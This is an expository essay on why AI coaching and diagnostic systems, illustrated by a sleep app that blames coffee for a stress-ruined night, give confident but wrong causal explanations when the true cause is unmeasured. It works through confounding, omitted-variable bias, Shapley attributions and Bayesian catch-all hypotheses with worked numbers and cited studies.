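# Confident causal explanations from AI systems when the true cause is not measured

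## Explaining an outcome from incomplete data

People ask AI systems that coach, recommend or diagnose why something happened, such as why they slept restlessly or why a machine stopped. When the system attributes the outcome to a cause, it is giving a causal explanation based on the data it has, which seldom cover everything that affected the outcome. If the main cause is unmeasured, meaning it is absent from the data, the system can still give a fluent and plausible explanation, which may be wrong.

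Suppose a user wakes up tired and asks a sleep-coaching app why they slept badly. The app has a log of their coffee, bedtime, steps and heart rate. They drank much more coffee than usual, so the app answers that the coffee spoiled their night. But the user was also under stress at work, which no sensor records. The stress kept them awake and led them to drink the extra coffee. The coffee may have made their sleep somewhat worse, but the stress had a larger effect.

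Systems that give such answers already exist. For more than a decade, tracking apps showed people what had changed and left them to interpret it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* that language models now offer interpretations too, including explanations of why a person slept poorly. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) presents a group of language-model agents that turn long wearable records into sleep guidance, and smaller models that could give such guidance on the user's own device.

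The links in the case are not equally well supported. The randomized trial *Dose and timing effects of caffeine on subsequent sleep* found that 400 mg of caffeine four hours before bedtime shortened sleep by about 51 minutes on average compared with placebo. *Is Stress Taking the Pleasure Out of Food?* found that highly stressed people increased their intake of caffeinated drinks. The link between a stressful day and a bad night has the weakest support. A diary study of students, *What Role Do Perfectionism and Cognitive Pre-Sleep Arousal Play in the Link Between Stress and Sleep?*, found worse sleep after stressful days. In *Effects of mental contrasting on sleep and associations with stress*, participants rated their sleep lower after days of above-usual stress, but their Fitbit trackers did not measure shorter sleep. *Daily Relations Between Stress and Electroencephalography-Assessed Sleep*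 followed people for 15 days with recordings of brain activity and found that pre-bedtime stress did not predict that night's sleep once the analysis adjusted for other factors, though short nights did predict more stress the next day. The case therefore stipulates that stress disturbed this user's sleep, because that can't safely be assumed of everyone.

### Association and cause

Two things are associated when knowing one helps predict the other. Coffee and bad nights are associated for this user if bad nights are more common after days of heavy coffee. Coffee is a cause of bad nights if changing how much the user drinks, while keeping the rest of the day the same, would change how often bad nights occur.

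In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) use an invented family of 20 Greek gods, some of whom receive heart transplants, to show how far association and causation can diverge. Of the 13 who receive a transplant, 7 die (54 percent), and of the 7 who do not, 3 die (43 percent), so transplants are associated with death. But the example also specifies how each god would have fared with and without a transplant. Ten of the 20 would have died if all had received one, and 10 would have died if none had, so the operation has no average effect on the death rate. The observed gap could arise if the gods who received new hearts were sicker to begin with.

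A counterfactual is what would have happened under the other treatment. The coach's explanation includes the counterfactual that the user would have slept better without the coffee, given the same day at work. Let Y(1) be last night's sleep with the coffee and Y(0) be last night's sleep without it. The coffee affected that night's sleep if Y(1) and Y(0) differ. Because the user drank the coffee, only Y(1) occurred, and no additional sensor could have recorded Y(0).

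A confounder is a common cause of a supposed cause and its outcome, which makes the two move together even if neither affects the other. Stress at work is a confounder of coffee and sleep. In an example from Hernán and Robins, an investigator wants to know whether one pedestrian's looking up makes others look up. She finds that pedestrians do look up together, and then that they tend to do so when they hear a thunderous noise overhead. The association is real, and it would persist in a data set of any size, but it does not measure the influence of one pedestrian on another. (VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, define the word by what an analyst has to hold fixed to remove the bias, which takes in some variables that are not themselves common causes.)

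If the log recorded stress, the coach could compare heavy-coffee and light-coffee days with the same level of stress. Analysts call this adjustment, and it works only for factors they have measured. *Caffeine intake from different dietary sources and its association with sleep quality*, a study of employed adults, found that caffeine intake still predicted poor sleep after adjustment for factors including age, gender, education and chronic disease. People who match on those four factors can still have different workloads.

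A proxy is a measured variable that varies with an unmeasured cause and can be mistaken for it. Coffee is a proxy for stress in the user's log because days of heavy coffee tend to be stressful, though coffee may also do some harm itself. Proxies can be useful. Hernán and Robins give the example of a study of exercise and heart disease, where adjusting for income as a proxy for socioeconomic status removes part of the confounding. The sleep coach's mistake is presenting the proxy as the cause.

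A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. This case has three arrows: stress → coffee, stress → bad sleep, and coffee → bad sleep. Coffee and bad sleep are associated along two routes. One is the direct arrow, the effect that the coach claims to describe. The other is coffee ← stress → bad sleep, which statisticians call a backdoor path because it has an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. The user can compute only the combined association from the log. If the user tossed a coin each morning to decide how much coffee to drink, stress would no longer influence the amount. This would remove the arrow from stress to coffee, and the remaining association would be the effect of the coffee.

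### One night and many nights

Whether coffee generally harms this user's sleep is a separate question from whether it spoiled last night's sleep. Philosophers use "type causation" for claims about kinds of events and "token causation" for claims about a particular event. *From Type to Token* (2026) ties type causation to regularities across populations, and token causation to what would have happened to this event under different conditions.

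Courts also distinguish between whether something can cause an outcome and whether it did so in a particular case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused the diabetes of the individual women. The court found the general claim arguable only for the 80 mg dose, and the individual claim unproven in both test cases. Dawid and Musio note that everyone may agree that a woman took the drug and developed diabetes, yet still be uncertain whether the drug caused it. The sleep coach faces the same kind of uncertainty on the morning after.

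The average effect of coffee is the mean, over many nights, of the difference coffee makes. It can be zero even when individual effects are not. Among the 20 gods, the transplant killed six who would otherwise have lived and saved six who would otherwise have died. A large average does not establish the effect in a single case either. The caffeine trial's mean loss of 51 minutes is compatible with much larger losses on some nights and none on others. A long log of the user's own nights helps because it replaces other people's average with the user's, but it still gives only an average, and nobody can rerun last night without the coffee. Dawid and Musio show that, for this reason, data on exposures and outcomes typically give only a range for the probability that an exposure caused a particular outcome.

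The claim "It was the coffee" also has no definite meaning until the coffee is compared with an alternative, such as no coffee, the usual amount, or the same amount at noon. The claim could be true for one of these comparisons and false for another. In the caffeine trial, the dose shortened sleep by 51 minutes when taken four hours before bedtime. When taken eight hours before, it shortened sleep by an estimated 29 minutes, a difference from placebo that was not statistically significant.

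### Two kinds of unmeasured cause

If a log records coffee but not stress, and the two are correlated, a system will attribute some of the effect of stress to coffee. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) describes a model that projects how a person's readings would change with different habits. The paper lists changes in diet, changes in medication, illness and psychosocial stress as unmeasured factors that may confound the observed patterns. Illness, for instance, keeps people off their feet and disturbs their sleep, so if the log doesn't record it, a day of few steps can look like the cause of poor sleep.

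Now suppose instead that a neighbour's car alarm went off at three in the morning. The log doesn't record that either, but the alarm was unrelated to how much coffee the user drank. Over many nights, alarms go off as often after heavy coffee as after light coffee, so they make sleep more variable but leave the estimated effect of coffee correct on average. The coach can still explain that one night wrongly. It may estimate the effect of coffee accurately, find heavy coffee in the log and name it as the cause, even though the user would have slept soundly without the alarm. A longer log would make the estimate more precise but still wouldn't record the alarm.

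Whether an unmeasured cause is independent of a measured one depends on which other variables the analysis uses. An alarm raises a sleeper's heart rate, and coffee may do so too. Suppose the coach compares nights with the same raised heart rate. On the nights without coffee, something else must have raised it, so an alarm is more likely than on the nights with coffee. Sleep on those coffee-free nights is therefore worse than on coffee-free nights in general, which makes coffee look less harmful than it is. To be confident that an unmeasured cause leaves the estimates correct, an analyst has to assume that it is independent of all the measured variables used in them, including heart rate.

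### Predicting well and explaining badly

An AI sleep coach with no record of stress may forecast the user's nights quite accurately. It predicts a bad night after a day of heavy coffee, and a bad night tends to follow, because the user drinks more coffee on stressful days and sleeps badly when stressed. The forecasts are accurate only while heavy coffee and stress occur together. If the coach blames the coffee and the user gives it up, the stress continues, and the coach predicts good nights that do not come.

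Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tested for this kind of failure in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using a simulation where the true causes were known. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained a standard machine-learning model to predict who would renew. They withheld two causes of renewal from the model: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs each had run into. They then used a feature attribution method, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The attributions linked reporting more bugs to a higher chance of renewal, and larger discounts to a lower chance. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, running into one makes renewal less likely, and a discount makes it slightly more likely.

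Customers' unmeasured need for the product explains both errors. Customers who need it report its bugs and also renew, while the sales force gives the large discounts to customers who seem uninterested. The attribution for the state of the economy was correct because the simulation made the economy independent of the other inputs and of the unmeasured causes. The attribution for advertising was wrong even though the researchers had measured all of its confounders. Advertising had no effect on renewal, but it was correlated with two inputs that did, and the model used it as a proxy for them. These errors need not matter to a finance department that only wants a revenue forecast, but a team that used the same attributions to decide what to change would wrongly conclude that more bugs would increase renewals.

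Accuracy is also weak evidence of a correct explanation because, as Shmueli (2010) shows in *To Explain or to Predict?*, a "wrong" model can predict better than the correct one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the outcome's own variability, the model's squared bias, and the variance that comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to minimize the bias, because a biased model misstates the relationship. Predictive accuracy depends only on the total error, which can be smaller for a biased model with low variance.

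Measuring every cause would still not be enough to turn attributions into causal statements. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Eating 100 grams of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 40 units, as much as diabetes does. A large breakfast can account for a high reading, so a model given both the breakfast and the reading should lower its estimate of the chance of diabetes. Shapley values, a feature attribution method that averages how much an input changes the prediction across all combinations of the other inputs, therefore give a large breakfast a negative score. Interpreted causally, that score would imply that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe could rule out this interpretation only by using a causal graph in which breakfast and diabetes both have arrows into glucose.

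### Three faults of an explanation

The breakfast score describes fairly well how to predict diabetes from those two inputs, but it explains diabetes itself very poorly. An explanation can be wrong about how to predict an outcome from the available data or about the outcome itself, and it can also claim too much certainty.

An explanation may misreport how the model reached its output. If the sleep coach's prediction rested mainly on bedtime but its text blamed coffee, the text would be unfaithful to the model, regardless of what had kept the user awake. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction, and that a convincing one can misstate what drove the model. An older debate is about whether attributions should be faithful to the model or to the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020),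 in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and contrast credit scoring with biological discovery. Even attributions that are faithful to the data can be wrong about the world. In the breakfast example, the Shapley values follow the associations in the data, and those associations are misleading.

An explanation is wrong when it names a cause that did not produce the outcome, as when the coach blames coffee for a night that stress ruined. An explanation can also be more confident than the evidence allows, which Zhu and colleagues call epistemic overreach. Even a true explanation can have this second fault. If coffee really had spoiled the night, the coach would have been right only by luck, because it would have given the same answer from the same log if stress had been responsible.

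The subject here is errors about the world and unwarranted confidence. Whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer is a separate research problem. Solving it would not have helped the tired user, because an accurate report that the model relied on coffee would still have left out the stress.

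## Omitted-variable bias: measured factors credited with unmeasured effects

A short formula gives the share of an unmeasured cause's effect that ends up credited to a measured factor. Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a measured factor X and an unmeasured cause Z:

Y = bX + cZ + noise

Here b is the effect of one more unit of X while Z stays the same, c is the effect of one more unit of Z, and the noise is unrelated to either. An analyst with no record of Z can only fit a line to X and Y. As the data grow, the slope of the best-fitting line tends to Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). The variance, Var(X), measures how much X varies, and the covariance, Cov(X,Y), measures how far X and Y vary together. Substituting the equation for Y gives

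Cov(X,Y) = b·Var(X) + c·Cov(X,Z)

and dividing by Var(X) gives

estimated slope = b + c·Cov(X,Z)/Var(X)

The analyst wanted b, and the remaining term is the omitted-variable bias. The fraction in that term is the slope of the line predicting Z from X, or the extra amount of the unmeasured cause that typically accompanies one more unit of X.

An unmeasured variable biases the estimate only if it both affects the outcome and is correlated with the measured factor. The bias is zero if c is zero. For example, the user might drink more coffee when a certain colleague is in the office, but the log can leave out the colleague, who has no influence on the user's sleep. The bias is also zero if Cov(X,Z) is zero, as with the neighbour's car alarm, which ruins sleep but goes off no more often after heavy coffee drinking.

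The bias has the same sign as c times the covariance. In scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a simulation of hourly wages, more able people earn more and are more likely to have a college degree. Both links are positive, so a model with no measure of ability overstates the degree's effect on wages. If one link is positive and the other negative, the model understates the effect of the measured factor or reverses its sign, as with the discounts that Dillon and colleagues simulated.

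### The coach's estimate in numbers

Suppose that the user's sleep follows this rule:

minutes of lost sleep = 5 × cups + 40 × stress + noise (variance 400)

Stress is 1 on half of all days and 0 on the rest, and it affects how much the user drinks:

cups = 1 + 2 × stress + noise (variance 1)

The user thus averages one cup on calm days and three on stressful ones. (Both noises are normally distributed. This gives a few days an impossible negative amount of coffee, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

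The variance of stress is 0.25. The covariance of cups and stress is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the variance of cups is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2. Each extra cup therefore comes with 0.5/2 = 0.25 units of extra stress. The coach estimates that each cup reduces sleep by 5 + 40 × 0.25 = 15 minutes, three times the true effect.

On an average day, the user drinks two cups of coffee and loses 30 minutes of sleep. On a stressful day, the user drinks three cups, and the coach attributes 15 extra minutes of lost sleep to the third. In fact, the extra cup accounts for 5 minutes and the stress, which is half a unit above its average, accounts for 20. The coach has attributed half of the stress effect to coffee, and the other half appears in its records as unexplained sleep loss. If the user cuts one cup, they will gain 5 minutes of sleep rather than the 15 the coach predicted.

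A user with different habits would get the opposite advice. Suppose someone drinks less coffee when stressed, averaging three cups on calm days and one on stressful days. The covariance is now −0.5 and the estimate is 5 − 10 = −5. The coach would conclude that each cup adds five minutes of sleep, although coffee harms this person's sleep exactly as much as it harms the previous user's.

Replacing the straight line with a more flexible model does not solve the problem. With these numbers, the best forecast from coffee alone is a curve that is steepest at two cups, where the probability of a stressful day changes fastest with coffee. Its slope there is 25 minutes a cup, so the flexible model is further from the truth than the line in that range. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Machine Learned Causal Models*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) derive limits on the size of the bias for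 models of this general kind. Analysts can use these limits to test how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change a conclusion.

### More data and better forecasts do not reveal the error

After ten nights, the 95 percent confidence interval around the coach's estimate would typically be wide enough to include the true value of 5 minutes a cup. After 100 nights it would run from about 12 to 18, and after 10,000 nights from about 14.7 to 15.3. The interval accounts for chance variation in which nights were logged but not for a variable missing from the log, so a longer log makes the coach more certain of a wrong estimate.

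Testing the forecasts on new nights doesn't expose the error either. The table compares three ways of forecasting this user's sleep by their root-mean-square error, in minutes. In the last column, the user's habits have changed and the number of cups is random, with the same average and spread as before.

| Forecast uses | Minutes lost per cup | Typical error, usual habits | Typical error, cups decided by chance |
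|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, with the fitted slope | 15 | 24.5 | 31.6 |
| Coffee, with its true effect | 5 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Coffee and stress | 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

As long as the user keeps their usual habits, the wrong slope forecasts better than the true one, because it uses coffee as a sign of stress. Given enough new nights to test on, a developer who chose between the two coffee-only models by accuracy would always choose the wrong slope. The true slope forecasts better only when something other than stress, such as the coach's advice, determines how much coffee the user drinks.

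The developer would see from the 20-minute error in the last row that stress was worth recording, but nobody can compute that row without a record of stress. This problem comes from a habit described in *Are predictive models enough?* (2026). People who build predictive models commonly take their job to be predicting the outcome they want from the variables they have. According to the post, causal theory helps them decide which variables they need but don't have.

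Statistical methods designed for causal questions have the same limit if they adjust only for measured variables. Dillon and colleagues applied one such method, double machine learning, to their simulated subscribers. It uses the other measured variables to predict both the factor of interest and the outcome, then relates the parts of each that they don't predict. The method corrected the error about advertising, whose confounders were all in the data, and found no evidence that advertising affected renewals. It still estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because the customers' need for the product was missing from the data and the method could not remove its influence.

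### How feature attributions inherit the bias

A coach built on a machine-learning model would probably not report a slope. It would report a feature attribution for last night, often a Shapley value. Write v(S) for the model's expected prediction when only the inputs in a set S are known. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φ(j) = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

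where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and the weights add up to one.

In a linear model with independent inputs, learning the value of input j moves the expected prediction by its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. The size of the move doesn't depend on which other inputs are already known, so every term in square brackets is the same, and so is their weighted average:

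φ(j) = coefficient × (value − mean)

Any bias in the coefficient carries over directly to the attribution. For the night after three cups, the coach's Shapley value for coffee is 15 × (3 − 2) = 15 minutes. This correctly explains the model's forecast, which was 15 minutes above average because of the coffee.

Other attribution methods would not avoid this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that for linear models, several popular methods, including gradient-based ones, return the model's weights. Applied to the coach, these methods would return the same 15.

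Recording stress would correct the model, but the attribution would then depend on which version of the Shapley value the developers had chosen. The marginal version calculates v(S) by filling in the unknown inputs with typical values, whatever the known ones are. The conditional version uses values that usually occur with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, so they differ for coffee and stress, which are related. For the same night, the marginal version gives 5 minutes to coffee and 20 to stress, which are the true effects. The conditional version gives about 10 to coffee and 15 to stress, because three cups are evidence of a stressful day and coffee is therefore credited with part of the effect of stress. The bias formula does not cover this error, which arises even though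 nothing is missing from the data.

### Proxies and activators

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, show when a non-zero importance score identifies a cause. Their score is the average change in a model's prediction when a yes-or-no input switches from 0 to 1 while the other inputs stay the same. They assume that the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, that the dependences in the data match the causal graph, and that no input is a consequence of the outcome. If every variable is also measured, an input has a non-zero score exactly when it directly causes the outcome.

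When a direct cause is unmeasured, an input can also get a non-zero score because it is what Cheng and colleagues call a proxy or an activator. A proxy is a measured effect of the unmeasured cause. Coffee is a proxy for stress, so even if coffee did not affect sleep (b = 0), the coach would still attribute 10 minutes of lost sleep to each cup. An activator is a measured cause of the unmeasured cause. If the app could read the user's calendar, a deadline would be an activator, because deadlines cause stress and stress spoils sleep.

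Cheng and colleagues treat both proxies and activators as suitable substitutes for the missing cause. That is reasonable for checking whether a model has picked up a real mechanism, but the difference is crucial for someone seeking advice. Moving the deadline would reduce the stress and improve the user's sleep, whereas giving up a harmless drink would achieve nothing. The score is non-zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the direction of causation.

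A model can credit an input that is neither a direct cause nor a stand-in for one. Suppose that the office gives out free coffee on half of all days, chosen at random, and that the user drinks one extra cup on those days. (The total variance of the noise in cups stays at 1.) The extra cup makes the user lose 5 minutes of sleep. But if the log records free coffee, a model with both inputs will credit a free-coffee day with saving more than 11 minutes of sleep, for any given number of cups. This is because three cups on a free-coffee day are weaker evidence of stress than three cups on an ordinary day, and the model can use that information only through the free-coffee input. The model's estimate for coffee also becomes more biased, rising from 15 to 16.4 minutes a cup, because the free-coffee input accounts for some of the variation in coffee that had nothing to do with stress.

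Cheng and colleagues prove that a simple check can remove some of these false positives. If the proxy has no effect of its own on the outcome, an input that merely influences the proxy is independent of the outcome, and the analyst can discard it. The check wouldn't remove free coffee, because free coffee is associated with sleep through coffee's effect on this user's sleep.

### Simulations that leave a variable out

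Cheng and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated causal graphs with 10,000 simulated records each, using logistic regression and random forests. When every variable was measured, the inputs with non-zero scores matched the true direct causes almost completely. When they hid up to six variables but left a proxy or activator for each hidden cause in the data, the match was still between about 84 and 99 percent. Those figures include proxies and activators as correct answers, even a harmless proxy such as coffee.

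Cheng and colleagues also hid direct causes that had no measured cause or effect, like the car alarm. In graphs with 40 variables, logistic regression recovered 83 percent of the direct causes on average when two such causes were hidden and 70 percent when six were, with wide variation between graphs. The model's accuracy also fell, from 79 to 65 percent. They sensibly advise against using the scores to explain an inaccurate model, but low accuracy is an unreliable sign that a cause like stress is missing, because a measured proxy can recover some of the accuracy while misleading the explanation. In the table above, giving coffee its true effect leaves a typical error of 28.3 minutes, and using it as a proxy for stress reduces that to 24.5.

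High fidelity, meaning close agreement between an explanation and the model it describes, is no better as a safeguard. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people in two groups and withheld from the model a variable that directly affected the outcome. They explained the model's predictions with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each one, and measured how closely the explanations reproduced the predictions in each group. When the withheld variable had its largest effect, the gap in fidelity between the groups was 1.55 percentage points for a neural network without the variable and 0.09 points for one with it. For logistic regression, the gap was almost the same without the variable (0.06 points) as with it (0.07). Yet the remaining input was correlated with the withheld variable, so by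 the bias formula its coefficient in the logistic regression should also have included some of that variable's effect. The fidelity gap did not reveal this bias because fidelity compares the explanation with the model, not with the process that produced the data.

In real data, a variable's measured importance can also change when other variables are added. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) examines a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO on whether borrowers repay. The researchers measured a variable's importance by how much a model relies on it, and calculated the range of that importance across all models that predict almost equally well. The percentage of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance was clearly important when it was the only input, but its range of importance included zero once the researchers added other variables.

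Donnelly and colleagues found that a risk score from an outside agency stayed important whichever measured variables they added. But the dataset lacks variables such as income, so they asked how informative an unmeasured variable would have to be for a good model to do without the score. It would be informative enough if the models that remained once it was held fixed were right 68 percent of the time. Their best model was right 71 percent of the time. An analyst who looked only at the measured variables would have concluded that a good model needs the score.

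The researchers tested their method by hiding a variable in versions of four real datasets where they had set the true importance themselves. The intervals contained the true value more often than the 80 percent target, and dropping the corrections made coverage worse. However, the researchers gave the method the true values of two quantities that describe how much the hidden variable matters, which an analyst with real data would have to judge. The intervals also describe how much a model relies on a variable when predicting, so even a correct interval doesn't establish that changing the variable would change the outcome.

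### The defence that attributions describe only the model

Developers of attribution methods can reply that the attribution itself contains no error. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* states that an explanation in medical AI describes the model, not the world, and this is right as a description of the mathematics. "Coffee raised the forecast of lost sleep by 15 minutes" is true of the coach's model and useful to an engineer debugging it. But a user who asks about their night expects to hear something much closer to "Coffee made you lose 15 minutes of sleep," which is false.

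The defence therefore depends on whether people who use attributions make claims only about the model. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which presents models that predict live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high score for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing that variable would change her chance of a live birth, and gives residual confounding as one reason. Yet it also proposes that clinicians base individual counselling on the same scores, which it calls a "feature-level risk explanation". A patient who hears that a factor raised her risk has little reason to think the statement is only about a model.

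*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, on recovery from a type of brain haemorrhage, also cautions that its scores from SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based method, do not establish causes. The caution appears under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", and the same passage describes a causal graph of hypothesized pathways and plots of each factor's "risk contributions" for individual patients. Two papers can't show how common such causal wording is, and both include the disclaimer. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an article on exploratory analysis in medicine, says the distinction between predictive importance and causation is often overlooked in practice, and that authors sometimes describe important features as causes of disease without noticing.

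Some uses of attributions make no sense under the defence that scores describe only the model. Haufe and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where a model predicts which patients will die and researchers search its attributions for treatments to change. Changing a treatment is worthwhile only if the treatment affects the patient, which such scores cannot show. Haufe and colleagues want developers to state which question a method answers, and under what assumptions, before anyone relies on its scores. For the coach, one of those assumptions would be that nothing missing from the log affects both coffee and sleep.

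## Explaining a single event when the main cause was not recorded

Even with an accurate estimate of coffee's average effect, the coach can attribute a bad night to coffee when the neighbour's car alarm ruined it. The coach has to choose among candidate causes, and if these include only the things it records, it can never choose the alarm. The remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, the possibility that the cause is none of the listed ones.

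### A bad night with and without the catch-all

Suppose late coffee is the main cause of 15 percent of this user's bad nights, alcohol of 10 percent, late exercise of 5 percent, and something unrecorded of the other 70 percent. The log for last night shows late coffee but no alcohol or late exercise. The user has late coffee on 30 percent of nights anyway, so it often appears in the log when something else caused the bad night.

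By Bayes' theorem, each candidate's updated chance is its prior chance multiplied by how probable last night's log would be if that candidate were the cause, divided by the sum of these products for all candidates.

| Main cause | Prior chance | Relative chance of this log | Product | Updated chance | Updated chance, no catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late coffee | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 42% | 100% |
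| Alcohol | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Late exercise | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Something unrecorded | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 58% | – |

The log raises the chance that coffee was the cause from 15 to 42 percent, but coffee is still probably not the cause. A coach without the catch-all rules out alcohol and exercise and has only coffee left, so it would give coffee a 100 percent chance even if the prior chance had been 1 percent.

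For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each bad night has one main cause, which rules out nights that neither coffee nor stress would have spoiled alone. It also assumes that the log includes all coffee, alcohol and exercise. The user is assumed to be as likely to have skipped alcohol and exercise on nights that coffee spoils as on nights that an unrecorded cause spoils, so that factor cancels. Finally, the calculation assumes that the unrecorded cause is unrelated to coffee. If the cause is instead stress, and the user has late coffee on 60 percent of the nights that stress spoils, the probability that coffee was the main cause falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.42), or 26 percent.

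The probability that coffee was the cause also depends on how often the user drinks it late. With the same prior chances, that probability would be 18 percent if the user drank late coffee every night, because the coach would learn nothing from last night's coffee. It would be 81 percent if the user drank late coffee on only 5 percent of nights. The coach without the catch-all gives 100 percent in both cases.

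Bayes' theorem requires a complete list of hypotheses. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, a review for the US Department of Defense, admit that "exhaustiveness is often obtained by fiat". Their own example has three hypotheses: the enemy will attack one objective tomorrow, attack another, or stay in its defensive position. An analyst who considered only these three could never conclude that the enemy was about to retreat.

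### Where the prior for the catch-all could come from

The 70 percent in the example is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the three listed causes keep their proportions, the probability that coffee was the cause is 80 percent with a catch-all of 30 percent and 16 percent with a catch-all of 90 percent. It falls below 50 percent once the catch-all exceeds 62.5 percent.

The user's own log can give a rough estimate of the share of bad nights due to unrecorded causes. Suppose that half of the good nights show no late coffee, alcohol or late exercise, and that 35 percent of the bad nights show none either. Something unrecorded must have spoiled that 35 percent. Unrecorded causes also spoil some nights when the user had coffee or a drink. If these causes occur independently of the user's habits, only half of the nights they spoil will be free of the listed factors, as on good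 nights. The 35 percent is therefore half of their total, so unrecorded causes account for 70 percent of all bad nights (0.35/0.5).

This estimate is too low if the unrecorded cause also affects the habits. If stress doubles the rate of late coffee from 30 to 60 percent on the nights when it spoils sleep, fewer of those nights are free of the listed factors, and the same calculation gives 40 percent when the true figure is 70. The coach could check by asking the user about noise, worry and illness each morning for a few weeks. The answers could be wrong, but they would identify some of the unrecorded causes.

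*Concordance of wearable device sleep metrics with patient-reported sleep quality* (Srivali and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) is a systematic review of five observational studies with 2,006 participants, in which wearable devices explained only 2.5 to 16.2 percent of the variation in subjective sleep quality. The remaining 84 to 97.5 percent can't be used as the catch-all, because unexplained variation is not a share of causes.

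The main reason is that the devices' readings describe the night itself, such as how long the person slept and how long they lay awake. Coffee and alarms might have changed those readings. If an alarm cuts the night short, the tracker registers short sleep, so the alarm's effect counts as explained variation even though the alarm was not recorded. Coffee was recorded, but its effect counts as unexplained if it makes sleep feel unrefreshing without changing the tracker's readings.

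Much of the unexplained variation may also be unrelated to what disturbed the person's sleep. The sleep researcher Fiona Baker told Patient Care Online (2026) that people's ratings depend on factors such as their memory of waking and how disturbing it felt, as well as how long they were awake. Device error adds to the gap between ratings and tracker data. Srivali and Cheungpasitporn report that the trackers underestimated time awake during the night by 7 to 30 minutes. *Scientists Discover a Serious Problem With Sleep Trackers* (Cassella, 2026) reports that in one of the five studies, a Fitbit agreed acceptably with laboratory measurements for 82 percent of good sleepers but only 39 percent of people with insomnia. A better tracker would not close the whole gap, because earlier studies also found poor agreement between people's ratings and laboratory recordings, as *Assessment of Subjective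 and Objective Sleep Quality from Wrist-Worn Wearable Data* (Yetton, McDuff and colleagues, 2024) notes.

Even with a perfect record of causes and outcomes, the share of variation a cause explains would not be its share of the blame. If a user has the same coffee at the same hour every night, coffee explains none of the variation between nights, although it may be harming sleep on all of them. For the user whose stress led to extra cups, coffee explained 43 percent of the variation in lost sleep, while its own effect accounted for about 5 percent. The review is good evidence that a tracker's readings correspond only loosely to what the tired user is asking about, but it can't provide the 70 percent figure.

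### People overlook what a list leaves out

Experiments with fault trees suggest that if a coach left the catch-all unstated, users would not remember enough of the other things that disturb sleep. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one that listed reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems".

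One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. Mechanics who noticed the gap should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems". The second group's estimate for that branch was higher than the first group's, but only by about half as much as it should have been.

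The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. An app that lists coffee, tea and energy drinks separately, next to a single line for everything else, may therefore make caffeine look more important than it is.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they also failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for this error: people may not think of causes that aren't shown, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust would be a particular problem with a coach that seems to know a lot about the user. Users of a typical coach also get less help than the mechanics did, because the shortened tree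 still had a branch for other problems, while a coach that blames coffee doesn't mention other possible causes.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have debated the same gap in connection with inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. The best-known objection comes from van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*. His argument runs as follows:

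1. People can compare only the hypotheses that someone has proposed.
2. Comparing them shows which one the evidence favours. It doesn't show how the winner would fare against a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.
3. To believe a hypothesis is at least to consider it more likely true than not.
4. So to believe the winner, a person must already think that the truth is more likely than not to be among the proposed hypotheses.
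5. The comparison gives no support for that prior belief, so the winner may be only the best of a bad lot.

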